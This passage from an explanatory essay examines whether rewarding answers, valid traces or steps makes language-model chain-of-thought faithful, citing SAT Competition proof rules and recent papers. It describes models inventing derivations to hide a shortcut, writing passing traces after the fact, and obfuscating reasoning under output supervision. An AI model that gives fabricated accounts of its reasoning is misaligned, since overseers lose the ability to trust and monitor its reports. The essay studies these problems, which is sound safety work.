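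The reward does not guarantee an honest account. In the factoring example, a model that always copies 89 from the file would give that answer after any trace. If its output were only the number, every trace would earn a reward of about zero, so the reward would not encourage the model to mention the file.

### Giving credit only for valid traces

A developer could copy the SAT Competition's rule and give a model credit only if its answer comes with a valid trace. Whether this made the traces more faithful would depend on how much knowing the answer helps a model write one. Knowing that a formula is unsatisfiable does little to help a model write a proof, so a model that produces one must do most of the work of finding it, either internally or in writing. If the work is long enough, much of it has to be in writing.

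A factor of 8,633 is different because anyone who has the number 89 can prove it correct with one multiplication. The rule would give full credit both to the invented search and to an honest trace in which the model states that the number came from the file and then confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. In this case, the rule would neither help nor harm faithfulness.

Grading a model's written reasoning during training is likely to do harm when an honest account would fail. A model that answered from a hunch would get no credit for admitting it but full credit for inventing a derivation, so training would make invented derivations more common. When the SAT Competition required proofs, developers switched off techniques that they could not log. A model under a similar rule might also give up its shortcuts, or it might keep them and learn to write a passing trace afterward.

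There is also a case for the rule. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) states that feedback on each step encourages more faithful reasoning, while rewards for the answer alone let a model earn reward by relying on memorized patterns and superficial cues. This claim comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not from its own results. Korbak and colleagues warn that grading the steps may make traces less faithful, but they also think it could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge.

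A stronger version of the rule would take the answer from the trace itself. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it, so the answer has to come from the written steps. But this works only for questions that translate into code, and it does not show why the model chose that program.

Asking a model for better justifications without changing its training seems to do little. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on judging the sentiment of 100 short texts. When the prompt asked it to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that mattered to the answer barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt raised this share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. These results come from a single model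 and an easy task, and they do not show what training would do.

Developers could also separate reasoning from proof by letting the model reason in a trace that nobody grades, then rewarding it only for the proof it submits to the checker. This may not fully protect the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding only the output can distort the reasoning before it. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Training can also reinforce safe-looking traces because they make safe-looking outputs more likely. The paper presents a countermeasure for each effect.
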